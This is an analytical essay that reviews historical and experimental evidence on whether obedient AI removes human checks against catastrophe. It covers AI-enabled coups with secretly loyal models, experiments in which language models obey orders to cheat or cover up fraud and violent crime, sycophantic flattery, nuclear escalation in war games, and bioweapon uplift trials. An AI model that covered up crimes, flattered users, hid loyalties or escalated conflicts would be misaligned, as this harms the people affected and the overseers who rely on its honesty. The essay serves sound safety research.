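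Stanislav Petrov's story is similar. He was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983 when Soviet satellites reported an American missile attack. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the high tension of the time, with the United States preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, and he was right. Many retellings credit him with saving the world.

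Pavel Podvig, who has studied the Soviet nuclear forces for decades, doubts that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The alarm went up the chain automatically, through at least three more command centres, and only the country's top leaders could have acted on it. The Soviet Union did not plan to launch on a warning alone. Its leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command to ready the forces, and then waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig still thinks Petrov showed courage, because the designers of the system took pride in having computers make the assessment.

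If Podvig is right, a slow procedure with several layers mainly protected the world in 1983, and one officer's mistake would not necessarily have been fatal. American planning had less delay built in, because it let the president launch before most of the attacking warheads had landed.

Arkhipov and Petrov both caught errors, but neither refused a wicked order from someone who understood the situation. An obedient tool could still catch errors, perhaps better than a tired officer. It could not replace a subordinate who refuses out of conscience. The two most famous near misses give almost no evidence about how often such refusals work.

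### Eighty-one years

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the chance of nuclear use had been a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding it for this long would have been 44 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would have been 92 per cent. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one, although the two imply very different futures. It is strong evidence against a risk as high as 5 per cent a year, which would have left less than a 2 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear use for this long.

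The record is more informative about deliberate use than about accidents. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union failed in Afghanistan, and neither used nuclear weapons against opponents who had none. Leaders under very different governments showed this restraint for decades, which is hard to attribute to luck. Luck is harder to rule out with accidents. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, a Soviet submarine crew may have held back a nuclear torpedo partly because a man got stuck in a stairway with his signalling equipment. The US Defense Department counts 32 accidents in which American nuclear weapons were launched, fired, detonated or lost. None caused a nuclear explosion, partly because of engineering and perhaps partly by chance.

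Fear of retaliation also restrained most of these leaders, and somebody with the world's only superhuman tool would have nobody to fear. The nearest precedent is the four-year American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which began with the destruction of two cities. Truman dropped no more bombs after that, but he had few of them and the public was tired of war.

Perhaps a hundred people have had the final say over nuclear weapons since 1945. Even if none of them chose to use the weapons after Truman's first decision, the true share of such leaders who would do so could still be as high as about 3 per cent. That may be tolerable with nine nuclear states, but if a million people had comparable power, 3 per cent would be 30,000 people. Ordinary owners might well be less dangerous than heads of state, who face wars and rivals, but the nuclear record can't establish that. On the other hand, heads of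 state had to get through elections or long party careers, which tend to weed out anyone openly suicidal.

### How rulers fall

Shear's mad king does limited harm because someone eventually kills him or his subjects stop listening. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted how 303 authoritarian leaders lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008. The last column below adds what an obedient AI might do for a ruler facing the same threat.

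| How the leader fell | Leaders | Share | What an obedient tool might do for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% | Take the place of the officers and guards who would stage it |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% | Take the place of troops who might not fire and workers who might strike |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% | Watch the opposition and break it up early |
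| Assassination | 20 | 7% | Detect plots and guard the ruler |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% | Help only if it outmatches the invader's own tools |

The figures support Shear's view that rulers depend on the people around them. They are weaker evidence that subordinates refuse terrible orders, because insiders who overthrow a ruler often want his job. The count also leaves out rulers who died in office, including some of the worst, such as Stalin and Mao. Officials at every level helped carry out Mao's Great Leap Forward, and many of them reported harvests that did not exist. The famine it caused killed tens of millions of people.

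Tyrants' need for other people's cooperation has ended many reigns, but it has often failed to stop mass killing in time. This weakens Shear's explanation of why disaster has not already happened. Tyrants also lacked the means to reach everyone, faced opposition from other states, and eventually died.

Sometimes, though, troops hold back at the decisive moment. On 18 August 1991 the Soviet vice-president, the defence minister, the head of the KGB and several others confined President Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea. The next day they declared a state of emergency and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, defied them from the parliament building, and tens of thousands of people gathered to protect it. The plan to storm it relied partly on Alpha, the KGB's commando unit. Alpha's officers expected a massacre and did not want to take part, and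 several senior commanders were quietly in touch with Yeltsin. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles early on 21 August, but the building was never stormed. The defence minister withdrew his troops later that day.

Nobody has settled whether the officers disobeyed. Members of Alpha later said that they had refused to attack, while leading plotters denied ever giving the order. Each side had a motive for its account, since refusing had become honourable and ordering an attack would have been a crime. Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mostly try to work out which side will win and then join it, because they want to avoid fighting each other. On that theory, the plotters failed largely because soldiers expected them to lose. The officers may have acted from both conscience and calculation, but whatever their reasons, they needed time to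 hesitate and people to consult.

Armies often obey orders to attack people in their own country. In October 1993, Russian President Boris Yeltsin ordered tanks to shell the parliament building, where his opponents were holding out. The generals hesitated, but the tanks fired. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against the protesters in and around Tiananmen Square. His superiors replaced him, and the army went in under another commander. One officer's refusal achieves little if the next officer will comply. Refusal protects people when many refuse together, or when a ruler is too unsure of his troops to give the order.

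### Coups without accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove that uncertainty. They think one person could seize power, even in an established democracy, with AI systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers.

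The most direct way would be to replace people with machines that obey only the leader. Developers could build in the loyalty that a leader would otherwise have to earn from soldiers and keep. A head of state who is also commander-in-chief can plausibly demand that military robots follow his orders, and in a crisis the army may adopt them before anyone has decided what they should do when his orders break the law. He would not need to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way.

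A leader could also hide whom the machines obey. The head of an AI company might tell its AI researchers to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to later ones, including those the army uses. The generals would believe the systems obeyed them, when in fact they obeyed the head of the company. Researchers have already trained models that conceal a goal until a chosen moment, although Forethought considered such deception, as of early 2025, basic and easy to discover.

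Finally, a few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves. Davidson and his colleagues estimate that companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030 if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain. An executive with sole access to such a workforce could use it to hack the army's robots or build new ones in secret. Today, raising a private army takes so many people and so long that somebody would notice and stop it.

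Obedient robots in Moscow would not have worried about a massacre or telephoned the other side, as officers there did. Robots would have made less difference in Beijing, because the army found a willing commander anyway. The historical evidence therefore supports a limited version of the argument. Automation would make obedience certain rather than just common, which matters most to a would-be dictator who doubts his troops.

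Forethought proposes safeguards to deliberately recreate the dispersal of power that happens to come from relying on human staff. Under its proposals, no one person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Armies should buy from several suppliers whose systems come from independent AI developers, and keep off-switches that don't depend on the AI's judgement. Outside auditors should inspect models and their training data for hidden loyalties. Developers should train systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and should share their best strategy tools with legislators of different parties as well as the president. More tentatively, Forethought suggests banning autonomous weapons that fire on a country's own citizens.

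Davidson and his colleagues admit that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to power. They reply that governments can't rewrite suppliers' terms on their own, and that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. They find it harder to address constitutional crises, in which the parties disagree about what the law is. If military AI deferred to a committee that interpreted the law, the committee could stage the coup. Human armies avoid this problem because they would probably ignore a supreme court that declared itself the government.

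Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, shares much of this worry. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, he warned that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power". He expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

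Part of the essay assumes, as Shear does, that the geniuses do what people want. In that case, Amodei worries about individuals who would use them to destroy, and probably more about governments and companies that would use them to seize power. He argues that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane those people are willing to be. AI has no such limits unless somebody gives it some. He fears that a very small number of people could control an army of drones, and that AI could read a whole country's communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government.

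He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most serious threat, followed by democracies that lead in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, his own included. He does not trust nuclear deterrence to stop a takeover, because AI might find a rival's hidden submarines, or surveillance and propaganda might bring down a state without a clear moment to retaliate. A balance between several AI powers would not be enough either, because each government could still crush its own population.

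Amodei would deny China advanced chips and arm democracies with AI, but forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. He acknowledges a risk in this, comparing well-armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. The Decoder reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to influence regulation, which Amodei denies. Whatever his motives, history supports the claim that autocrats depend on willing helpers, but there is no precedent for testing his prediction of an unbeatable drone army.

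### From tyranny to extinction

Davidson and his colleagues warn of atrocities and of a ruler who might dominate the world indefinitely. Amodei, writing about seizures of power, warns of a global totalitarian dictatorship. Neither argues that a coup would kill everyone.

An AI-enabled coup could fairly easily lead to lasting oppression, which would itself be a catastrophe. Past tyrannies ended when insiders turned on the ruler, the public revolted, another country invaded or the ruler died. Successors often relaxed the worst policies, as Khrushchev did after Stalin and Deng Xiaoping after Mao. AI systems that obeyed a ruler could stop disloyal insiders, put down revolts and keep following his instructions after he died. They could also hold off invaders if his country had far better AI than the rest.

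Rulers have had a practical reason to keep people alive, because they needed soldiers, workers and taxpayers. AI that could do all the work would remove this reason, but it would not give a ruler a motive to cause human extinction.

Some rulers have preferred ruin to defeat. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's remaining industry, transport and supplies. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, worked against the order, though he later exaggerated his role, and many officials and commanders never carried it out. In October 1962 Fidel Castro urged Khrushchev to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded Cuba, but Khrushchev rejected the idea. Hitler's order is the best historical case for Shear's argument because he knew what he was asking for, and his subordinates prevented much of the destruction that an obedient tool in control of the explosives would have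 carried out.

But Hitler wanted to destroy a country, not the species, and both men faced the prospect of defeat. A tyrant who has used such a tool to beat every rival has little reason to despair. The danger of extinction is greater when two rulers have such tools, one of them is losing, and the loser has a weapon that could kill everyone.

### A cult with money and chemists

Aum Shinrikyo is the closest thing we have to a test of what a small group with apocalyptic aims can do. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, prophesied a final war and had his followers make weapons for it. The cult had thousands of members, including chemistry and biology graduates from good universities, and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars by some estimates. It released the nerve agent sarin in the Japanese city of Matsumoto in 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 14 and injuring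 many more. It also tried to use biological weapons, but those attempts killed nobody.

Richard Danzig led a study of the cult, *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), for which he and his colleagues interviewed members in prison. Some of the obstacles they describe came from a lack of knowledge. The biologists lacked the practical skill that people usually learn in the lab from someone experienced, and the cult never found a good way to spread what it made. The chemists did better because more of what they needed carried over from ordinary chemistry.

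Other obstacles came from the cult's organisation. Asahara valued devotion above competence. The strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund weapons programmes, but it distorted their development and made members less honest in judging the results. Members needed secrecy, so they couldn't consult outside experts freely. They also rushed the subway attack because they expected a police raid.

Conscience also played a part at least once. Seth Carus writes in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* that a cult member assigned to fill devices with a toxin for a subway attack apparently had qualms and used something harmless instead. Five days later the cult attacked the subway with sarin, and the men who carried the bags did as Asahara wished.

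A capable AI adviser would have helped most directly with the knowledge the group lacked, because it could have explained procedures and helped work out what had gone wrong. It would also have eased some of the organisational trouble. Fewer people would have needed to know the secret, and if machines had filled the devices, nobody with qualms would have had to do it. The adviser might also have told Asahara about failures that his followers preferred to hide. Candid advice could save a well-meaning minister from a terrible mistake, but it would also make a murderer more effective. It would not have made Asahara patient or consistent, but he might have needed less patience and consistency to succeed.

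Amodei mentions Aum in explaining why such attacks are rare. People with the skill to release a plague usually have careers and a lot to lose, while people who want to kill at random usually lack the discipline to acquire the skill. He fears that AI will change this by giving anyone the expertise. He also grants that most disturbed attackers may not stick with a project that takes months, even with an AI's guidance. But Aum kept at it for about five years, so we can't count on organised groups to give up. Such groups are rare, however, and few others have combined so much money and scientific training with a wish to bring about the end of the world.

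### Gaps in the record

This evidence comes from perhaps a hundred nuclear decision-makers, a handful of crises and one well-studied cult. The people who left the accounts also had reputations to protect. The story of B-59 stayed hidden for decades because the submarine commanders wanted it to, and Speer created much of his own legend. Many of the cult members who explained the cult's failures were facing execution.

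We can't judge how lucky humanity has been from its survival alone, because a war that killed everyone would have left nobody to look back. But a nuclear war that destroyed ten cities would have left plenty of people to record it, so the absence of such a war since 1945 is some evidence about the risk.

The largest gap in this history is that no earlier weapon replaced the people who helped its owner. The Soviet Union came closest in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system for retaliating after a nuclear strike had killed the country's leaders. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand*, its designers considered a fully automatic version that would have launched the missiles without any human decision. Soviet leaders rejected it and left the last step to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.

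## Experiments on people who give orders to AI and take its advice

Researchers can test on a small scale what happens when an obedient machine replaces a human helper. They can give the same order to a person and to an AI system and compare what each does. They have also studied what happens when an AI gives advice and a person decides whether to take it.

### Orders to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) report 13 experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. More than 8,000 people took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. Many of the experiments used a game that psychologists have long relied on to measure dishonesty. Participants watched ten rolls of a die and reported each result, earning one US cent for each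 point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest player earned 35 cents and a player who reported ten sixes earned 60.

In one experiment, 597 Americans either reported die rolls themselves or had a simple program report them. Those who used the program differed in how they could instruct it.

| Who reported the rolls | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
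| The participant | 95% |
| A program that followed the participant's rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| A program trained on examples the participant chose (always honest, sometimes inflated or always six) | about 50% |
| A program with a goal, which the participant set on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

When the researchers let another 801 people choose whether to use the program, about half did, and they cheated at nearly the same rates. Köbis and colleagues think people hold back from cheating partly because they like to see themselves as honest, and a dial lets them collect the extra money without telling a program to lie. If so, a tool can make its controller's orders worse, which goes further than Shear's claim that it adds power without adding wisdom.

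The figure for the dial needs careful interpretation because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time. But a third to a half of those who counted as dishonest turned the dial all the way to profit, compared with the one in six expected if they had chosen at random.

People mostly give orders to modern AI in words. Köbis and colleagues asked 390 participants to write instructions for both a human agent and a machine. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and this share did not clearly differ between the two kinds of agent. The researchers then gave the instructions to GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, and to 975 people, who could earn a bonus by doing what the writer intended.

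GPT-4 and people both followed honest instructions more than 96 per cent of the time. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4 complied in 93 per cent of cases and people in 42 per cent. In a game about tax, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35 per cent of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. GPT-4 obeyed 61 per cent of the orders to declare nothing, and people obeyed 26 per cent.

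This is the nearest anyone has come to testing whether an obedient tool removes a human check. The check was real but imperfect, since two people in five went along with the cheating at dice. It would matter more for a plan that needed several helpers. If five people each had a 42 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that all five would agree is about 1 per cent. At 93 per cent each, it is about 70 per cent, and higher still if the helpers are copies of one model that tend to make the same decision. But a controller can also look for willing people, as the Chinese army did in 1989 when it found another general.

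The human agents were strangers who risked losing only a few cents by refusing, whereas a soldier who refuses an order may go to prison, so people might comply more in real life. But the order was trivial, and many people who would fake a die roll for someone would not help to kill anybody.

### Which orders a machine refuses

Köbis and colleagues also tested three warnings: a general statement that dishonesty violates fairness, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They put each warning either in the model's background instructions or at the end of the participant's message. Without a warning, Meta's Llama 3.3 obeyed 79 per cent of the orders to cheat fully at dice, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed 98 per cent. GPT-4 mostly refused after any of the warnings. The other three models, all newer, still cheated in most cases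 unless the ban came at the end of the participant's message.

A controller who wants to cheat has no reason to add such a ban. A developer could add it automatically, but would have to know in advance what cheating looks like in every task.

These models are old by late 2026, and developers can train new ones to refuse more or less often. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested 16 models in a scenario with no human participants. Each model had instructions to protect a company's profits and could do so by covering up fraud and violent crime. Twelve followed the criminal instructions in at least half of the runs, and seven of those did so every time. Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT 5.2 resisted.

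Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cheated at dice almost every time someone asked it to, so a model's obedience in small matters doesn't reliably predict what it will do in serious ones. The experiment also shows that models from different developers refuse at very different rates, so someone whose request is refused could benefit from trying other developers' models. People do seem to seek out compliant agents. When Köbis and colleagues showed participants how various agents had reported past rolls, participants preferred the dishonest ones, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

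As of late 2026, there seem to be no direct replications of the dice and tax experiments. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) studies the same subject with a theoretical model in which people choose the AI agents that act for them, and their choices determine how common each kind of agent becomes. The model holds people's preferences fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that delegating makes cheating feel less bad.

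In another experiment, reported in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave participants $10 to divide with a stranger. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer, though it did little more than pass on a payment code and made the session much longer. About 35 per cent used it anyway, and they gave away significantly less than the others. People whom the researchers classed as considerate were more likely to use ChatGPT than those classed as selfish, which makes it less likely that the users were just stingier to begin with. This fits the idea that they wanted to share the guilt.

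Delegation can also make people more cooperative. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) describes a game in which group members risk losing their savings unless together they pay enough into a common fund. Groups did better when a program played for each member. The program commits its owner in advance, so she can't back out later out of temptation or annoyance with the others. Tools might likewise help a million owners keep an agreement not to exhaust a shared resource.

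Who checks the result also matters. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) found that when the rules were unclear, people exaggerated less if a human took part in the checking. Tax offices that automate their audits may therefore catch more cheating but also provoke more of it. Krier's proposal to automate audits and the monitoring of public spending could run into the same problem.

### Flattery and the willingness to admit fault

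Critics of Shear's argument expect a capable tool to warn its controller before she makes a mistake. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an AI takes its user's side instead. They use "sycophancy" to mean that an AI excessively agrees with or flatters its user.

The researchers first tested 11 leading models, which endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did. They also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of them.

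In one experiment, 800 Americans each discussed a real quarrel of their own in a live chat with one of two AI models, one that endorsed what they had done and one that didn't. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments where 1,605 participants only imagined being in a quarrel. Of the participants who wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50 per cent after flattery.

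Participants nevertheless thought the flattering answers were better, trusted the model more, and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return to it. People who believed the advice came from a machine trusted it less than people who thought a human had written it, but it changed their views just as much.

The experiments had no neutral condition, because readers tended to take neutral answers as approval. As a result, the experiments can't separate the harm of flattery from the benefit of criticism. Part of the difference may come from people who would have felt justified on their own but changed their minds when an AI disagreed. To that extent, the results also support the view that a tool can make its user wiser. But many users would choose to go back to the AI that flattered them.

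A quarrel with a friend also differs greatly from a decision about a weapon or a vaccine. The participants had one conversation and mostly reported what they intended to do, so nobody knows how many apologised. A more capable model could give its controller much better criticism or much more convincing flattery, and the experiments can't show which it would give.

### Mistakes that people and AI catch

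Tests in medicine are cleaner because the questions usually have a right answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

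Whether the physicians resisted bad advice depended heavily on the AI's citations. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases if at least one source seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and harder questions may have produced both misleading citations and less confident physicians. Still, a more capable AI would presumably find better support for all its recommendations, including the wrong ones.

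A more accurate AI would also give wrong advice less often. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read cases with and without an AI's help. They were more accurate overall with the help, and did worse after seeing the AI's advice in only 0.6 per cent of observations.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several trials in which physicians using an AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone. They should have done so if people and tools corrected each other. In one trial, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, even though GPT-4 did very well on its own. In another, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients better than physicians without it, but took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial also found that pairing physicians with an AI brought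 no automatic advantage.

So there is good evidence that AI tools correct people's factual errors, but much weaker evidence that people correct the tools' errors. This difference will probably grow as AI improves, because the better informed a tool is, the more often a person who overrules it will be wrong. The person in control still has to decide what she wants, but she would be a poor safeguard against errors the tool missed.

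*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure made medical professionals rely more on an AI's estimates when they assessed tissue samples, while those with more experience relied on them less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. If two rival states shortened their reviews, their officials would have less time to check the AI's advice and would find it harder to correct.

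### Advice on matters of judgement

Many of a controller's most important decisions have no answer to look up. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied such decisions with 50 specialists in causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what causes what. Each specialist analysed data with an AI agent and recommended whether to extend a policy or end it. Each also faced four choices of method during the analysis, with two equally defensible options for each choice. The researchers flipped a coin to decide which option the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

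On those four choices, the specialists followed the agent 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The agent's leanings on method alone predicted 82 per cent of the final recommendations, though the researchers treat that result as exploratory. More than half of the specialists felt that the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When the specialists explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

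Either option was reasonable, so the specialists made no mistake, and the agent neither lied to them nor flattered them. Yet coin flips settled most of the analysis, and the specialists mostly didn't notice. This is hard to fit into either side of the dispute over obedient tools. The agent obeyed and the specialists decided, but their decisions came largely from preferences they didn't have beforehand. The difficulty Byrnes describes in separating advice from manipulation arises here even though the adviser has no desires of its own.

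AI can also shift people's moral views. In one experiment from *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), about 270 participants each talked with a model that favoured strict moral rules, one that favoured the best overall outcome, or one with no such programming. Those who talked with the rule-focused model came to favour rules more strongly, by enough to move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 78th percentile. The outcome-focused model moved people towards favouring outcomes by nearly as much. Either shift might count as an improvement, depending on who is judging.

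### Advice that improves judgement

The best-known evidence that AI can make people think better is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,200 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. Over three rounds, the model answered each person's own reasons with specific evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. This was surprising because psychologists had often thought that people held such beliefs to meet emotional needs, and that facts would not change them.

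The same year, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. For the study, more than 5,000 people in Britain discussed divisive political questions in small groups. An AI drafted a statement for each group based on its members' opinions, then revised it in response to their criticism. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended less divided than they began.

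Later work shows that AI persuasion can also lead people away from the truth. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and other colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. The model raised belief in the theory about as effectively as it lowered it, but instructing it to use only accurate information made it much less persuasive when arguing for the conspiracies. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that the methods that made models most persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

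So the 2024 result depended on the instructions. Costello, Pennycook and Rand told the model to argue against conspiracy theories, and somebody else could tell it to argue for something different. A controller may well become wiser if she asks her tool for the strongest evidence against her own plan, but she may make the public more foolish if she has it convince them that the plan is sound.

AI also appears to give reasonable advice about right and wrong. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's advice with that of the expert who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times. The 187 judges, who included business students, scholars and clergy, rated the two equally useful on average, and 57 per cent preferred the AI when they had to choose. But Cheng and colleagues found that people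 also rate flattery highly, so a high rating is weak evidence that advice is wise.

Advice that serves both sides of a conflict looks promising. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), pairs of strangers negotiated online for a bonus of up to $3. An AI then talked with them to learn what each wanted and proposed a revised deal, which they could reject. This improved the outcomes of the negotiations. It is a small example of the easy bargaining that Krier hopes for, between two sides that both want a deal.

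### War games

The experiment most directly relevant to catastrophe would put experienced officials in a simulated crisis, give half of them an AI adviser, and compare how often each group starts a war. Most published war games don't test this.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024) placed 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts recommended a response to the president and set rules for when a new AI-enabled weapon could fire. Language models played the same game separately. Their choices broadly resembled the experts', but the models could be more aggressive, and their simulated debates were unrealistically harmonious. The experts gave orders about a powerful tool but received no advice from an AI, so the game can't show whether such advice would have made them calmer or more aggressive.

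A field study, *Robots in the moral loop*, gave people moral advice about military decisions from either a robot or a human. The participants were wary of the robot. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and none described following it blindly. But people's accounts of what influenced them are not good evidence of what did. The specialists in causal inference also rarely mentioned their agent, though they had followed it most of the time.

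Other simulations have no human players. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) set models against each other as the leaders of imaginary countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that all five models were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes with nuclear weapons. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human ratings. These results give reason to worry about the advice a leader might get, but they can't show whether the leader would follow it. The models were also far weaker than those of late 2026.

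### The evidence side by side

| | Results that favour mutual correction | Results that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever receives a bad order may refuse it | Four of 16 models resisted covering up serious crime | GPT-4 obeyed 93% of orders to cheat fully at dice, and people obeyed 42% |
| The tool corrects the person | Physicians' accuracy rose from 71% to 83% | Leading models often took the side of people whom others judged to be in the wrong |
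| The person corrects the tool | Physicians held firm in 23 of 25 cases when wrong advice lacked support | They held firm in only 8 of 23 when it seemed to have support |
| Advice improves what people believe or want | Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 20% | A model could raise such beliefs about as well as it lowered them |

The favourable results come mostly from settings where someone had designed the AI to be accurate and the user had no reason to resist it. A minister who wants her vaccine to work is in roughly that position, but the dice experiments are a better guide to how a king who wants to crush his rivals would behave.

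In all these experiments, the participants risked only a few dollars, a test score or a change of opinion. With millions of lives at stake, people might take far more care, and models might refuse far more often. But a determined controller would also work far harder to get around those refusals than someone who stands to gain 25 cents.

Experiments like these also measure how most people behave, but when many people control powerful AI, the danger comes from the very few who would order a catastrophe. If one person in a million would do so, the chance that the 8,000 participants in the delegation experiments included such a person is less than 1 per cent.

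## Trials and forecasts of how much AI adds to a person's power to destroy

Someone who wants to cause a catastrophe may be unable to. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available resources, such as a search engine. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement, which the evidence doesn't always show.

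An uplift trial works much like a drug trial. Researchers randomly choose which volunteers get AI and which get only the internet, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Both groups then attempt the same task. Because researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, the task is either something harmless that takes similar skills or writing a plan that nobody will carry out. Judges score the results without knowing who had AI, and the uplift is the difference between the two groups' scores.

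### Plans and questions

Early trials found that AI added little. In a RAND study published in 2024, 15 small teams planned a biological attack, some with a language model and others with the internet alone. Experts saw no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The same year, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Those who had GPT-4 gave more accurate and complete answers, but by less than one point out of ten on average, and the difference could have been due to chance. Both trials used old models, RAND's from the summer of 2023, so their results are weak evidence about AI today.

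*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger trial of an unreleased model at Amazon. The 527 participants had at most some undergraduate training in the relevant science. Each played an attacker and wrote a plan involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material. Some used only the internet, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then used it to improve the plan the next day.

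The model made a material difference only to the radiological plans, and helped least with the biological ones. The more sceptical experts gave the average biological plan made with its help a 2.6 per cent chance of causing the 100 casualties it aimed for. But Amazon counted an improvement only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scale, for both new and revised plans, so it could have missed a smaller benefit in biology. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer crossed the threshold. A radiological weapon contaminates an area but can't copy itself, so it is a poor candidate for a recipe for ruin.

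AI makes a much larger difference on narrower tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had non-experts write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that participants with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those with only the internet. If one in ten succeeded with the internet alone, about one in three would succeed with AI. These participants only had to get the laboratory work right, whereas Amazon's also had to plan how to obtain materials and escape detection.

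Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, gave novices eight sets of hard, computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices were about four times as accurate with AI as without it. Experts using only the internet had also attempted four of the sets, and the novices with AI did better than them on three.

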